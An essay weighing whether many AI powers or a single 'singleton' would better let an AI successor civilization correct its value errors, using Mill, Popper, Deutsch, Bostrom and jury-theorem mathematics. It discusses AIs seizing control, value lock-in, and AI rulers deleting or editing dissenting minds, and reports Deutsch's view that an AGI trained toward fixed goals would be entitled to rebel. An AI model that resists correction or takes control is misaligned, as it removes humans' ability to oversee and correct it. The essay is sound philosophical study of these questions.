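# Many powers or one: which arrangement would let an AI successor civilization correct its own value errors?

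## The question and the terms it uses

A successor civilization is a society of AI systems that takes over main control of the future from humanity. Most writing about it concerns whether it will happen, whether anyone should want it, and which values the AI systems should start with. Those values will come from fallible people, companies and training methods, so some will probably be mistaken. A further question is whether many independent agents and institutions would find and correct these mistakes more reliably than a single coordinated agent would.

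Suppose a successor civilization depends on a vast number of small, simple minds to sort data, test designs and look after machinery. Many of these minds suffer. The agents in charge know this, and they understand the small minds better than any neuroscientist understands a rat, but they give the suffering no weight in their decisions.

Those who suffer from a civilization's value errors seem the natural ones to notice them, but some cannot protest. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, attributes a good deal of past moral progress to groups that faced subjugation and cruelty and then protested, went on strike and organised for themselves. Chickens cannot do that, and perhaps the small minds could not either, since a designer can build digital minds that never complain, or that enjoy a servitude which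 may still be bad. Someone else would then have to notice the error: an agent whose values happen to differ from its neighbours', a rival power looking in from outside, or, if the whole civilization is one agent, some part of that agent that takes up the question without prompting.

### Four steps from noticing to lasting change

In this report, error correction has four steps: someone notices a mistake, someone makes the case to others, those with power change course, and the change lasts. A civilization can fail at any step.

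Much of this sequence comes from work on human societies. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that present-day Western societies are probably committing some grave, large-scale wrong without knowing it, and asks what a society should do about that. He reasons that people will first have to recognise the wrong, whatever it is, and then change their laws and habits. Recognition takes more than one person. Suppose that a philosopher knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to make a fishing net that spares them. Dolphins will keep dying until somebody combines what the three know and tells the fishermen, or a legislature that can regulate them.

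A society can also know what it ought to do and be unable to do it. It may be too poor to make the change, it may be ruled by a despot who only wants to stay in power, or its constitution may be too rigid. Williams's example of rigidity is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to try to keep the slave states in the Union. If the states had ratified it, it would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and later generations from reopening the matter. Williams says that even the defenders of slavery should have allowed for the chance that they were wrong.

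Williams says less about whether a correction lasts, because his concern is speed, and some of his remedies would make corrections easier to undo. He would like legislatures to write sunset clauses, so that a policy lapses unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it. A civilization that had just learned to care about its small minds might not want their protection to lapse by default. The constitutional amendment that abolished slavery in the United States in 1865 has lasted partly because of the amendment procedure that Williams distrusts, though anything that makes a good change hard to undo will also protect a bad one.

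The steps need to be considered separately because an arrangement may help with one and hinder another. Among many independent agents, a neglected mind may be more likely to find an advocate, but there may be no one who can stop the practice everywhere. A single ruler could stop it quickly, if the ruler learned of it and cared.

### Successors, final values and value errors

The term "successor civilization" leaves open how the AI systems came to power and what became of the humans. The AIs might have seized control, in which case they would probably build a growing civilization of their own, according to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Or people might have handed control over. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, recommends doing so once the AIs have shown that they are trustworthy and good at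 moral reasoning. It compares a gradual handover to the way each generation passes control to the next without anyone deciding that it should. For instance, societies might grant political rights to digital minds, which would in time outnumber humans and make nearly all the decisions. The successor also need not be a single machine. In The Trajectory's interview *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats a worthy successor as a civilization rather than one entity.

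An agent's final values are the things it wants for their own sake. Most people want money as a means to other things, but many want freedom from pain for itself. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for the "orthogonality thesis", which holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, the agents in charge of the small minds could be brilliant and stay as indifferent as they are.

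A value error is a mistake in what an agent or a society ultimately aims at, rather than a mistake about facts or means. Williams does not need this distinction, since he thinks a persecutor who acts on a false moral belief is about as guilty as one who acts on a false factual belief. But the distinction matters a good deal for correction. Engineers with a false belief about steel will lose a bridge, which gives them a reason to think again. A civilization that ignores its small minds has no such reason, because nothing collapses and it may even save money.

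Value errors can also go unnoticed for a long time, because agents with different final values often want the same things as means to their ends. Today, people who think a good life consists of pleasant experience and people who think it consists of getting what one wants agree that good health helps. Forethought expects this sort of agreement to break down as technology improves. A life engineered for the greatest possible pleasure might be a uniform bliss with almost no desires, which the second group would regard as close to worthless. Value errors therefore do more harm as a civilization becomes better able to get exactly what it aims at.

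### What "error" can mean

Philosophers disagree about what could make a final value mistaken. Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes, so the civilization that ignores its small minds is in error even if none of its members would ever realize it. Others think that an agent's values can be judged only by its own reflection, so a value is an error if the agent would abandon it after improving its situation in ways that it accepts as improvements, such as learning more, imagining more vividly or becoming more consistent. On this view, an indifferent ruler is in error if understanding more fully what the small minds go through would change its mind. Most of the arguments below work on either view, and a note marks each exception.

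The exceptions arise where further reflection would not change a judgement. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, raised this difficulty against Simon Blackburn, who holds that moral judgements are closer to desires than to descriptions, and that doubting one's own judgement means suspecting that it would not survive improvement. Call a judgement stable if it would survive every change that its holder sees as an improvement. Other people's stable judgements can surely be wrong. Imagine, for example, a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants others to suffer and whom no amount of reflection would move. But if being wrong amounts to being unstable, my own stable judgements cannot be wrong, so I have a guarantee against error that I deny to everyone else. Blackburn answered that the test is what really is an improvement, which may differ from what I could recognise as one. Bex-Priestley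 (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, thinks that Egan is right about the guarantee but wrong to find it troubling, since on his account it rules out only an unhealthy kind of scepticism.

Suppose the successors reflect as long and as carefully as they like and still give the small minds' suffering no weight. A realist can say that they have missed something, and can worry that no arrangement of their society would ever reveal it. On the reflective reading, they have no error left to find by their own standards. Humans can still condemn them by human standards, but anyone who talks of error has to say whose reflection sets the standard. Forethought doubts that reflection would lead everyone to the same values, whether or not there is a moral truth. If there is one, it may seem so alien to most minds that they will not act on it. If there is none, agents that start from different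 points and reflect in different ways have little reason to converge.

### One power, many powers and the cases between

The most unified arrangement is a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its main powers are to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

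Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers more than tyranny. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart. So could a population with no government, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, because Bostrom counts the shared values and their holders together as an "agency". His most unusual example is a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once the code has enough followers, and they can tell who is complying, the holdouts do better by joining, and eventually everyone joins. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate what the whole society does, the society is a singleton.

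All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a race to colonise space that burns up the resources the racers want. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, good or bad. He also gave a simple reason to fear one, which is that everything depends on a single power. If a singleton goes wrong, no rival states are left to overtake it, take in its emigrants or set it an example.

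Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It can contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants may control its actions. A machine singleton might guarantee security and do little else, so that its subjects would hardly know it existed. It might even deliberately create diversity if that served its goals.

The number of powers at the top can vary independently of the number of outlooks beneath them. Forethought imagines a Stalin who copies his mind until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army is Stalin, which gives the regime many officials but only one point of view. A singleton that forms when cultures converge has no ruler or police, but if the shared values leave out the small minds, nobody is left with a reason to object. A world republic that protects its sects, universities and cranks has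 a ruler, but it also has people likely to object. The republic therefore looks better placed to notice an error than the leaderless consensus, although both are singletons.

The possible arrangements form a range. At one end is a single mind, whose copies and components all serve one set of final values. Next is a liberal singleton, which enforces a few rules, such as a ban on violence, and otherwise protects diversity, debate and dissent. Then comes a federation, whose members keep their own governments and values but share some decisions. A federation is also a singleton unless its members could, in a crisis, leave or band together and defeat the centre. At the other end is a plural order, in which there are several independent powers and none can overrule all the others. These powers may trade, sign treaties, ignore one another or fight.

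The line between one power and many is blurry, particularly for AI systems. Forethought describes two rival countries that build all their military and police AIs to obey a common treaty, each able to verify that the other has done so. The two would act as one power on everything the treaty covers and remain separate on the rest. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay hostile to the idea of a single power, grants that minds able to inspect themselves and bargain with great precision might combine into "a single super-agent" without any of them conquering the others.

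### Why the starting values may last

Williams's reasons for expecting error apply to a successor at least as strongly as to the societies he had in mind. First, nearly every past society had grave moral blind spots, and most of its members felt sure of themselves. Second, the risk of error grows with the number of moral questions. If a society is 95 per cent confident that it is not catastrophically wrong about each of fifteen independent questions, its chance of avoiding catastrophic error on all fifteen is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent. Williams considers these figures generous. Errors may not be independent for AI systems that share a training method, because mistakes with a common source tend to occur together. That would raise both the chance of having no errors and the chance of having many at once.

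Human societies have so far had time to work on their mistakes, partly because rulers die and their successors think differently. AI systems need not die, and they can choose the values of the minds they create. Forethought therefore thinks it fairly likely that some values will become fixed within the lifetimes of people now living. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Against Maxipok*, also think that values, institutions and distributions of power could become locked in during the coming century. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that if developers race to build a singleton and anyone survives, the values the winner programmed in at the start will determine almost everything that follows. Because of the risk of lock-in, Bentham's Bulldog would require AIs to be willing to change their values in response to new evidence and argument before any handover.

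Lock-in means a state of affairs that fixes some values or institutions for an extremely long time. Forethought prefers a more exact definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under that definition, global value lock-in happens at a given time if, before then, powerful actors might have ended up with many different values, and afterward they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt one from outside it. The definition doesn't require that powerful actors be unable to change course. A civilization could keep all its laws open to amendment and still be locked in if it no longer produced anyone who would raise the question of the small minds.

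## The case for open societies, and whether it carries over to artificial minds

The best-known case for letting people raise awkward questions, and for listening to them, comes from fallibilism, the view that any belief may be false, including beliefs about what matters most, however sure their holders feel. Fallibilists argue that no authority can certify that a belief is true, so people find their mistakes by exposing their beliefs to criticism and experience. People with power tend to shut criticism out, whether or not they mean to. A society that wants to find its mistakes should therefore leave criticism free, keep its rulers removable and make its changes small enough to reverse.

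### Mill on silencing critics

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill defends free discussion even against a government that has its whole people behind it. He argues that forbidding an opinion decides the question for everyone else without letting them hear the other side, which only an infallible judge could be justified in doing. Mill anticipates the objection that governments must sometimes act on beliefs that may be wrong, as when they levy taxes or wage wars, and replies that acting on a belief differs from protecting it from challenge. People may act on a belief that has survived every attempt to refute it, but if they forbid the attempts, they lose their reason for trusting it.

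Mill thought human judgement was worth relying on because people can correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience". Experience alone is not enough, because someone has to interpret the facts. In the civilization that neglects its small minds, the agents already have the facts about the suffering, but they have no one to argue with about what those facts mean.

Mill's hardest case is Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, who ruled what Mill calls the whole civilised world. Mill thought him just, tender-hearted and open-minded. Yet Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians, because he believed that reverence for the old gods held society together and saw nothing to replace it. Historians dispute how much of the persecution he ordered himself, but the argument requires only a ruler of that kind. His rule was close to a singleton with a wise and kind agent in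 charge, and he made the mistake out of a sense of duty. Part of his error was factual, since he was wrong about what would happen to Rome, and that should have made it easier to find.

Mill thinks persecution can defeat truth. He counts at least twenty outbreaks of the Reformation before Luther, all of which the authorities crushed, and he thinks Christianity survived in Rome only because the persecutions were short and far apart. He thinks truth's only advantage is that later people tend to rediscover it, until a rediscovery comes in a tolerant period. This requires a supply of new people and persecutors who lose interest, and a successor civilization might have neither.

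Free discussion also helps a correction last. Mill wrote that a true belief nobody has to defend becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth", and its holders may drop it at the first plausible objection. Suppose the successors learned to protect the small minds, then banned all argument on the subject to keep the reform safe. Mill thought such bans usually fail to keep every argument out, and nobody would be able to answer the first clever case for repeal that got through.

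### Popper on removing rulers and reforming by steps

The philosopher of science Karl Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) to trace the origins of totalitarianism. In his sense, members of an open society scrutinise their own values, institutions and traditions, while a closed society demands conformity to custom and deference to authority. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he considered democratic Athens the first open society and read Plato's *Republic* as a plan for a return to the closed society, under philosopher kings who would stop all change.

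Popper complained that political thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. In *From the archives*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) asked instead how a state can be constituted so that its people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. Any choice of ruler may prove mistaken, so a way to undo the choice matters more than the choice itself. Popper did not claim that majorities are usually right. In a passage of *The Open Society* quoted in Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010), he imagines that everyone under six feet tall votes to make everyone over six feet pay all the taxes. Rulers therefore need limits on their powers as well as elections that can remove them. Popper also worried about how far such a society should tolerate the intolerant.

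Much of the argument about AI successors is about who should rule, meaning which system, trained by whom, and with which values. Popper would have asked what anyone could do if the choice turned out badly.

He applied the same thinking to reform in a 1940 lecture, reproduced in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022). The utopian draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds everything to fit it. That takes a strong central power, perhaps a benevolent one, but even a benevolent dictator has trouble finding out whether his measures work, because his subjects do not complain freely. Rebuilding makes this worse because it inconveniences many people for years, and a planner who ignores the unreasonable complaints will miss the reasonable ones too. The work also outlasts the planner. By the time it is half finished, people may want something else, and the steps already taken may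 lead away from it.

Popper preferred to change one institution at a time, such as health insurance, taxation or the penal code, then observe the results and adjust. A small mistake does limited damage and is easy to reverse. He also wanted reformers to attack the worst existing evils before pursuing any ultimate good, since people agree more readily about misery than about perfection and, as he wrote, "those who suffer can judge for themselves".

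That last point fits a successor civilization least well. Piecemeal reform needs some prior agreement about what is bad, but the small minds may be unable to judge, or to tell anyone, and the agents in charge do not regard the small minds' suffering as an evil to attack. Some changes also cannot be made entirely in small, reversible steps. Humans could hand control to AI systems gradually, but past a certain point they could no longer take it back.

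Neither Popper nor his follower David Deutsch, a physicist, wanted as many centres of power as possible. In a 1988 article, Popper argues for two large parties over many small ones. When several parties govern in coalition, no party is clearly responsible for what the government did, so voters have nobody to dismiss. A party that loses outright is also more likely to re-examine its ideas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the two American parties usually share power between the presidency and Congress, so American voters have much the same difficulty. Deutsch agrees about America, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *David Deutsch* that checks and balances there dissolve responsibility until nobody is to blame for anything. However many critics a government has, they need somebody definite to hold responsible.

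A government can pass Popper's test and still decide slowly, wastefully or in ignorance, as Kuypers points out in a newsletter essay that proposes extending it. Project Syndicate's *democracy without democrats* raises a worse case, in which voters remove the people who believe in democracy. Likewise, a ruler who protected the small minds could lose office as easily as one who neglected them.

Either arrangement, one power or many, can pass or fail the test. A world republic whose citizens can vote out its government passes, although Bostrom would call it a singleton. A world of five independent, immortal dictators fails, because none of them can lose office except by force. Mill and Popper argued for freedom inside a society, and a world of many powers can lack that freedom in every one of them.

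### Deutsch's extension to artificial thinkers

Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, applied Popper's account of knowledge to machines in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). In his example, a child who watches an adult cut a groove in wood and gather kindling has to guess what the adult is trying to do. Most first guesses are wrong, so the child must also be able to criticise a guess and think of a better one. Deutsch argues that any thinking being, biological or artificial, must create new understanding in fundamentally this way, by conjecture and criticism, and he calls all such beings people. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a machine that can think in this sense. A chess program cannot, because its makers have improved it by narrowing what it can consider.

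Deutsch thinks a mind's goals are ideas like any others, which it invents and revises. He compares fixing an AGI's goal in advance, and using rewards and punishments to make it pursue that goal, to brainwashing a person, and he thinks the AGI would be entitled to rebel. He would raise AGIs much as parents raise children, and give them full rights and the same cultural membership as humans in an open society. He expects some to become criminals, as some humans do. But he thinks a mind forced into a single obsession gets worse at dealing with surprises, which puts the enemies of civilization at a disadvantage.

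Deutsch draws his evidence from prehistory. Early humans had the brains to innovate for hundreds of thousands of years but hardly did so. He argues that they used their creativity to copy their elders' culture exactly, and that each generation trained its children so thoroughly to conform that any new behaviour filled them with dread.

Slow progress can have other causes, such as small populations with few neighbours to learn from. Deutsch agrees that population matters but thinks it has never been the largest factor, since ancient Athens outdid the rest of the world at the time. If he is right, a society can contain a great many separate thinking minds and still correct almost none of its errors.

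Deutsch holds that the ability to think and the ability to revise one's aims come together, which conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Some of Deutsch's followers conclude that any general intelligence can correct its moral errors. Deutsch also predicted that programmers would have to stop training towards testable objectives before they could build an AGI. They kept the method, and it has taken AI much further than his account would suggest, which weakens the claim that a mind must choose its own goals in order to think well. The case for openness doesn't depend on that claim, because brilliant minds that never question their goals have even more need of outside critics.

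### Do the premises hold for artificial minds?

Mill and Popper assumed several things about human beings, and the assumption that they are fallible carries over most easily to artificial minds. Greater intelligence should reduce mistakes about facts, but a successor's first values will come from training that fallible people designed. Intelligence may also make a mind better at defending what it already wants. Mill noticed that gifted people in intolerant societies use up their ingenuity trying to reconcile their consciences with the official creed.

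The premise that knowledge is scattered is weaker for artificial minds. No human can hold everything that a society knows, but one artificial mind might know everything that Williams's philosopher, scientist and engineer know between them, or quickly copy the missing part from another mind. If openness served only to pool facts, a single well-informed ruler could do without it, though whether many judges who share the same facts beat one depends largely on how independent their mistakes are. But a mind that knows an objection may not press it. The agents who neglect the small minds, for example, could recite the case against themselves and never feel any reason to act on it. Separate people have separate concerns as well as separate information, so someone is more likely to care enough about a neglected question to keep raising it.

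Popper thought a dictator "bound to make bad use of his power". This is plausible for humans. Mill observed that princes used to unlimited deference come to trust their own opinions on nearly every subject. An artificial ruler might have no vanity or fear of rivals, if its makers got that right. But Popper's benevolent dictator goes wrong even without vices, because nobody brings him bad news. This problem would be severe for a ruler that controlled its subjects' hardware and could retrain any of them. It would have to make it safe for its subjects to contradict it, and they would have to believe it was safe.

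Of the premises behind the case for open societies, the turnover of generations most plainly fails for AI. Popper relied on it when he warned utopians that their successors might drop the plan, as did Mill when he trusted later ages to rediscover buried truths. AI rulers need not die. If they don't, dismissal is the only peaceful way to remove them, so Popper's test of whether rulers can be removed without violence matters even more for them than for human rulers. A society of AI systems could imitate mortality by giving every office a fixed term and by creating new minds whose values vary. Deutsch's account of prehistory suggests a limit to this remedy, because new generations of early humans brought almost nothing new when the old shaped the young to be like themselves. AI systems that choose the values of the minds they create could do the same far more exactly.

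Silencing human critics takes police, informers and prisons, and it makes martyrs. Milder pressure doesn't eliminate dissent: Mill thought that the social stigma of Victorian England left heresies alive in small circles of thoughtful people. An artificial ruler would find it easier to silence artificial critics. It could delete a critic, stop running it, edit out the objection, or never create a mind likely to raise it.

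Deutsch would answer that such suppression makes a civilization stupider, because it loses the creativity that would have solved its next unforeseen problem. He may well be right about broad suppression. But a ruler who removed only the inclination to wonder about the small minds might lose nothing in engineering or astronomy. If so, a civilization would lose the least problem-solving ability by silencing the critics of its values.

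### Copying, merging, editing, inspection and speed

Popper's method for dismissing rulers is a majority vote, which means little if a candidate can make a million copies of itself before the election. Deutsch points out that copying is expensive, because a copy needs hardware and the original must share its possessions with it. He was answering the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that robots with backups would be too invulnerable for any penalty to bind them. Deutsch replied that a court could still fine them. The expense limits the number of copies, but it also lets the rich buy votes, so a society of AI systems would need some other rule about who gets a vote. Copying also helps dissenters, because a heretic with a hidden backup could return once the persecution ended, and nobody would have to rediscover the heresy centuries later.

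Two minds that can merge could settle a disagreement by becoming one. Merging would also mean that Williams's philosopher, scientist and engineer no longer had to find one another. But if one mind that cares about the small minds merges with nine that do not, the merged mind may care only a tenth as much, or too little ever to act, and no separate mind will remain to object. The minds could preserve the disagreement by keeping copies of themselves from before the merger, if someone has a reason to run the copies again.

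Editing could change an artificial ruler's values overnight and keep them from reverting, which would help with the two steps of correction that humans find slowest. Somebody would still have to notice the mistake and argue for the change. But two groups with different values might stop trying to persuade each other and compete for access to each other's code instead, and whichever got in first would prevail, whether or not it was right.

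The effect of making artificial minds readable depends on who may read whom. Mill's heretics survived partly because they could keep their opinions to themselves. A ruler who could read its subjects' minds could find dissent before anyone voiced it. If the subjects could read the ruler's mind, they would learn of a bad intention before it did any harm, and they could check the ruler's promises in a way no voter ever has.

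Differences in thinking speed upset the timing of elections. Popper thought voters were qualified to judge a government because they had lived through its term and felt the effects. If a government thinks a thousand times faster than its voters, a four-year term gives it four thousand years' worth of thinking between elections. Deutsch doubts that such a gap would last. He told Patel that speed and memory are the only hardware limits on thought, and that slower thinkers can adopt the faster technology. Patel was not convinced that human brains could expand so easily. Even if Deutsch is right about the physics, whoever owns the faster hardware may not want to share it.

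### Errors of fact and errors of value

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that openness helps correct final values. Open societies are good at correcting mistakes of fact and policy because critics can point to a failed test or a tax that raises too little money. A wrong final value need not produce any such failure. Athens is an awkward example for Popper because its citizens questioned their traditions as nobody had before, yet they were a minority of the inhabitants, kept slaves, and voted to execute Socrates. Mill believed that the court honestly thought Socrates guilty.

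*Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013), a chapter from an online guide to *The Open Society*, summarises the answer Popper gave in a 1962 addendum to the book. He argued that moral standards, like scientific theories, have no authoritative source. People learn standards first by imitation and later by trial and error, as they discover what goes wrong with their actions and policies. Intuitions of right and wrong are indispensable but often badly misleading, as is a scientist's feeling of seeing the truth. If science can make progress without a final criterion of truth, ethics can too.

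Popper admitted that standards differ from hypotheses in a way that gives the sceptic some support. People create a standard, such as a set of traffic rules, by adopting it, but adopting a hypothesis does not make it true. A false hypothesis therefore still conflicts with the facts while people believe it, whereas once everyone has adopted a bad standard, they judge the results by it. Popper also conceded that argument persuades only people who are prepared to take it seriously. He added that an absolute moral standard would not change this, because an opponent could prefer a different one.

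Popper's reply shows that a society can learn about values by trial and error, but it gives no reason to expect the society to learn about values as quickly as it learns about bridges. Distant aims are especially hard to correct. Deutsch warned Patel that someone who subordinates every short-term goal to one fifty years away will find out that the distant goal was wrong only when it is too late to change.

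Resistance to a bad value comes mainly from the people it hurts or offends. An open society lets them speak. A closed society silences them and learns no more from failed experiments than an open one does, so openness seems more likely to correct value errors, even if the chances are poor.

### Correction without convergence

Both sides of that dispute assume that there is something for a society to get right. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) do not assume this in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They argue against what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate,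 which geometers can replace with a different postulate and still have a consistent geometry.

They assume the opposite, that disagreement lasts. Part of their reason is empirical, since many disagreements seem to survive more education, information and time to think. Communities differ, for example, over whether fairness means equal shares or shares according to need, effort or rank, and each answer leads to a different economy. Societies hold together anyway, through courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise. The image of the quilt comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing a quilt together than like seeing some deep truth more clearly.

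Leibo and colleagues accordingly drop the question of how to align AI with human values and ask, "How can we live together?" They want AI systems to know more about the setting they work in and to keep learning from feedback. Communities would shape the norms of the systems they use, and several overlapping authorities would share the decisions. They expect some agents to seek power in any complex society, so they would put less effort into perfecting the values of any single agent and more into institutions that stop any agent or coalition from gathering overwhelming power. They have AI systems among humans in mind, but the proposal would also suit a civilization of AI systems with values from many sources.

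If Leibo and colleagues are right, correction can mean changing the rules so that parties who still disagree can go on living together with less conflict, but it cannot mean getting closer to the one true set of values. They accept that better information can settle some disputes, and in those cases correction keeps its ordinary sense. Where values clash, a society may change course without anyone changing their mind. They mention the desegregation that followed the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*, which the federal government enforced on people who still disliked it.

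The small minds do badly on this account. They never protest, so a civilization could live in peace while they suffered. Leibo and colleagues deny that they are relativists, because people can study the means of coexistence rigorously and build them with care. That addresses a worry about disorder, but not whether a peaceful order can be wrong. They allow that plural societies condemn extreme acts such as war crimes, but they treat the condemnation as a principle that such societies defend for practical reasons. Courts and legislatures would have nothing to settle until someone inside the quilt took up the small minds' cause and started a conflict over it.

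People who disagree about whether moral truth exists can still agree on a minimal definition of correction. Under this definition, a society corrects its values when those who decide change them in response to reasons that they and others can examine, and when anyone can still reopen the question. Such a change may be for the worse. Desegregation qualifies, because judges acted on arguments and the losing side kept the right to argue. If several rival powers, tired of quarrelling over the small minds, signed a treaty and edited one another until nobody mentioned the subject again, they would have peace, but this would not count as correction because they had not changed their values in response to reasons.

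## When many judges are better than one

In an open society many people judge the same questions. Several simple mathematical models show when their combined judgement is more reliable than one person's. Much depends on how often each judge is right and whether the judges make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the oldest of these models in 1785. A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct. Every voter has the same chance of picking it, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Condorcet proved that if each voter is right more than half the time, the group's chance of choosing correctly rises with its size and approaches certainty.

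Suppose each judge is independently right 60 per cent of the time. Among three judges, all three are right in about 22 per cent of cases and exactly two in about 43 per cent, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. Among 101 judges, about 40 err on average, and the majority is wrong only if at least 51 do, so it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same arithmetic makes a majority less reliable than a single judge. A majority of 101 such judges is right about 2 per cent of the time, so a society would be about twenty times as likely to get the right answer by asking one of them at random.

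When members of a society share a moral mistake, voting can entrench it. Suppose the successors all learned in training to disregard the small minds, so that each has a 40 per cent chance of judging this neglect to be wrong. A vote would almost always confirm the neglect, and adding voters would make that outcome more likely. To correct the mistake, a minority would have to persuade others before the vote. It would not need to persuade everyone, because when judges are right about half the time, a small change in their accuracy greatly changes the majority's. If argument raises each judge's chance of being right from 45 to 55 per cent, the chance of a correct majority among 101 judges rises from about 16 to about 84 per cent.

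Having many judges helps more with noticing an error, because only one of them has to notice it. If each of 100 independent minds has a 2 per cent chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent, but it stays at 2 per cent if the 100 are exact copies that overlook the same things.

### Mistakes with a common cause

Members of real groups rarely make unrelated mistakes. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they still share evidence, language, concepts and methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that when one of these common causes misleads one voter, it tends to mislead the others.

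Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. Their voters usually do better than chance, but in some circumstances the facts before them are misleading and they all do worse. Larger groups are still more reliable overall, but they don't approach certainty.

If a common upbringing makes each judge right 70 per cent of the time on four-fifths of moral questions and 30 per cent of the time on the other fifth, each judge is right 62 per cent of the time overall. The majority of a very large group will be right on nearly all of the four-fifths and wrong on nearly all of the rest, so it will be right about 80 per cent of the time overall. On the misleading fifth, however, the majority is almost never right, while a single judge is right 30 per cent of the time.

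The value errors that last are likely to come from that fifth, because majorities will have settled the other questions correctly. So a civilization could have an excellent record of collective decisions and still have little reason to trust its majority about the errors that remain.

### What a group of near-copies is worth

A simple formula gives the number of independent judges that a group is worth. Let n be the number of judges and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The effective number of judges is

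n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

When n independent judges average their judgements, their errors partly cancel, and the variance of the average (a measure of how far it tends to stray) is 1/n of a single judge's. If the errors of any two judges have a positive correlation r, less cancels, and the variance is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single judge's. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance.

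If the correlation between judges is 0.1, 100 judges have an effective number of about 9 independent judges. If it is 0.5, they have about 2. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. A million judges with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 10 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar conclusion about dependent sources of information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to AI systems and found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent judges.

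Suppose a successor civilization consists of a billion minds descended from one successful system, with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors. Together they are worth about 1.1 independent judges, so a unanimous vote among them is hardly better evidence than the opinion of one. Dividing them among a hundred sovereign states would not change this. A singleton that maintained twenty different kinds of mind would have far more independent judgement.

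The voting rule also matters. Suppose there are 21 kinds of mind, each right 60 per cent of the time. The kinds err independently, but copies within a kind always agree. If each kind gets one vote, the majority is right about 83 per cent of the time. If each mind gets one vote, a kind that copies itself until it makes up more than half the population decides every vote, and the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. Voting by kind would require someone to decide what counts as a separate kind, and every kind would have a motive to present itself as several.

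Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, caution that the effective number measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority will be right. If a blind spot is concentrated in one subgroup of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions get worse. An average over many subjects can also mislead, because minds that err independently about bridges, medicines and weather could all be wrong together about the small minds.

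### Diversity and ability

Condorcet's voters choose between two given options, but a society also has to find options worth voting on. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that a diverse group can do this better than a group of the most able individuals.

Hong and Page ran a computer simulation in which 2,000 points lie on a circle and each has a random value between 0 and 100. An agent starts at some point and tries three fixed jumps, such as 1, 4 and 11 places clockwise. It moves whenever a jump leads to a higher value and stops when none does. In a group, each agent starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when every member is stuck. They ranked all possible agents by how well they did alone, then compared a group of the ten best with ten picked at random. When jumps could be up to 12 places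 long, the random group reached an average value of 94.5 and the best group 92.6. The best agents tended to use similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem that assumes no agent always finds the best solution, another agent can improve on any worse solution where one gets stuck, and one agent is better than all the rest. If the pool of candidates is large enough, then some randomly chosen group will outperform an equally large group of the best agents.

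The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that the theorem is false as stated, because an agent might "improve" on a solution only by moving to an equally good one. She found the repaired theorem trivial, because its assumptions already guarantee that all the agents together find the best solution and that the best agent alone sometimes does not. The "group of the best" is many copies of that one agent. In her example, fifty random picks from six agents will almost certainly include all six, whereas the best fifty out of 10,000 picks will almost certainly be fifty copies of the top agent, which is not how people hire staff.

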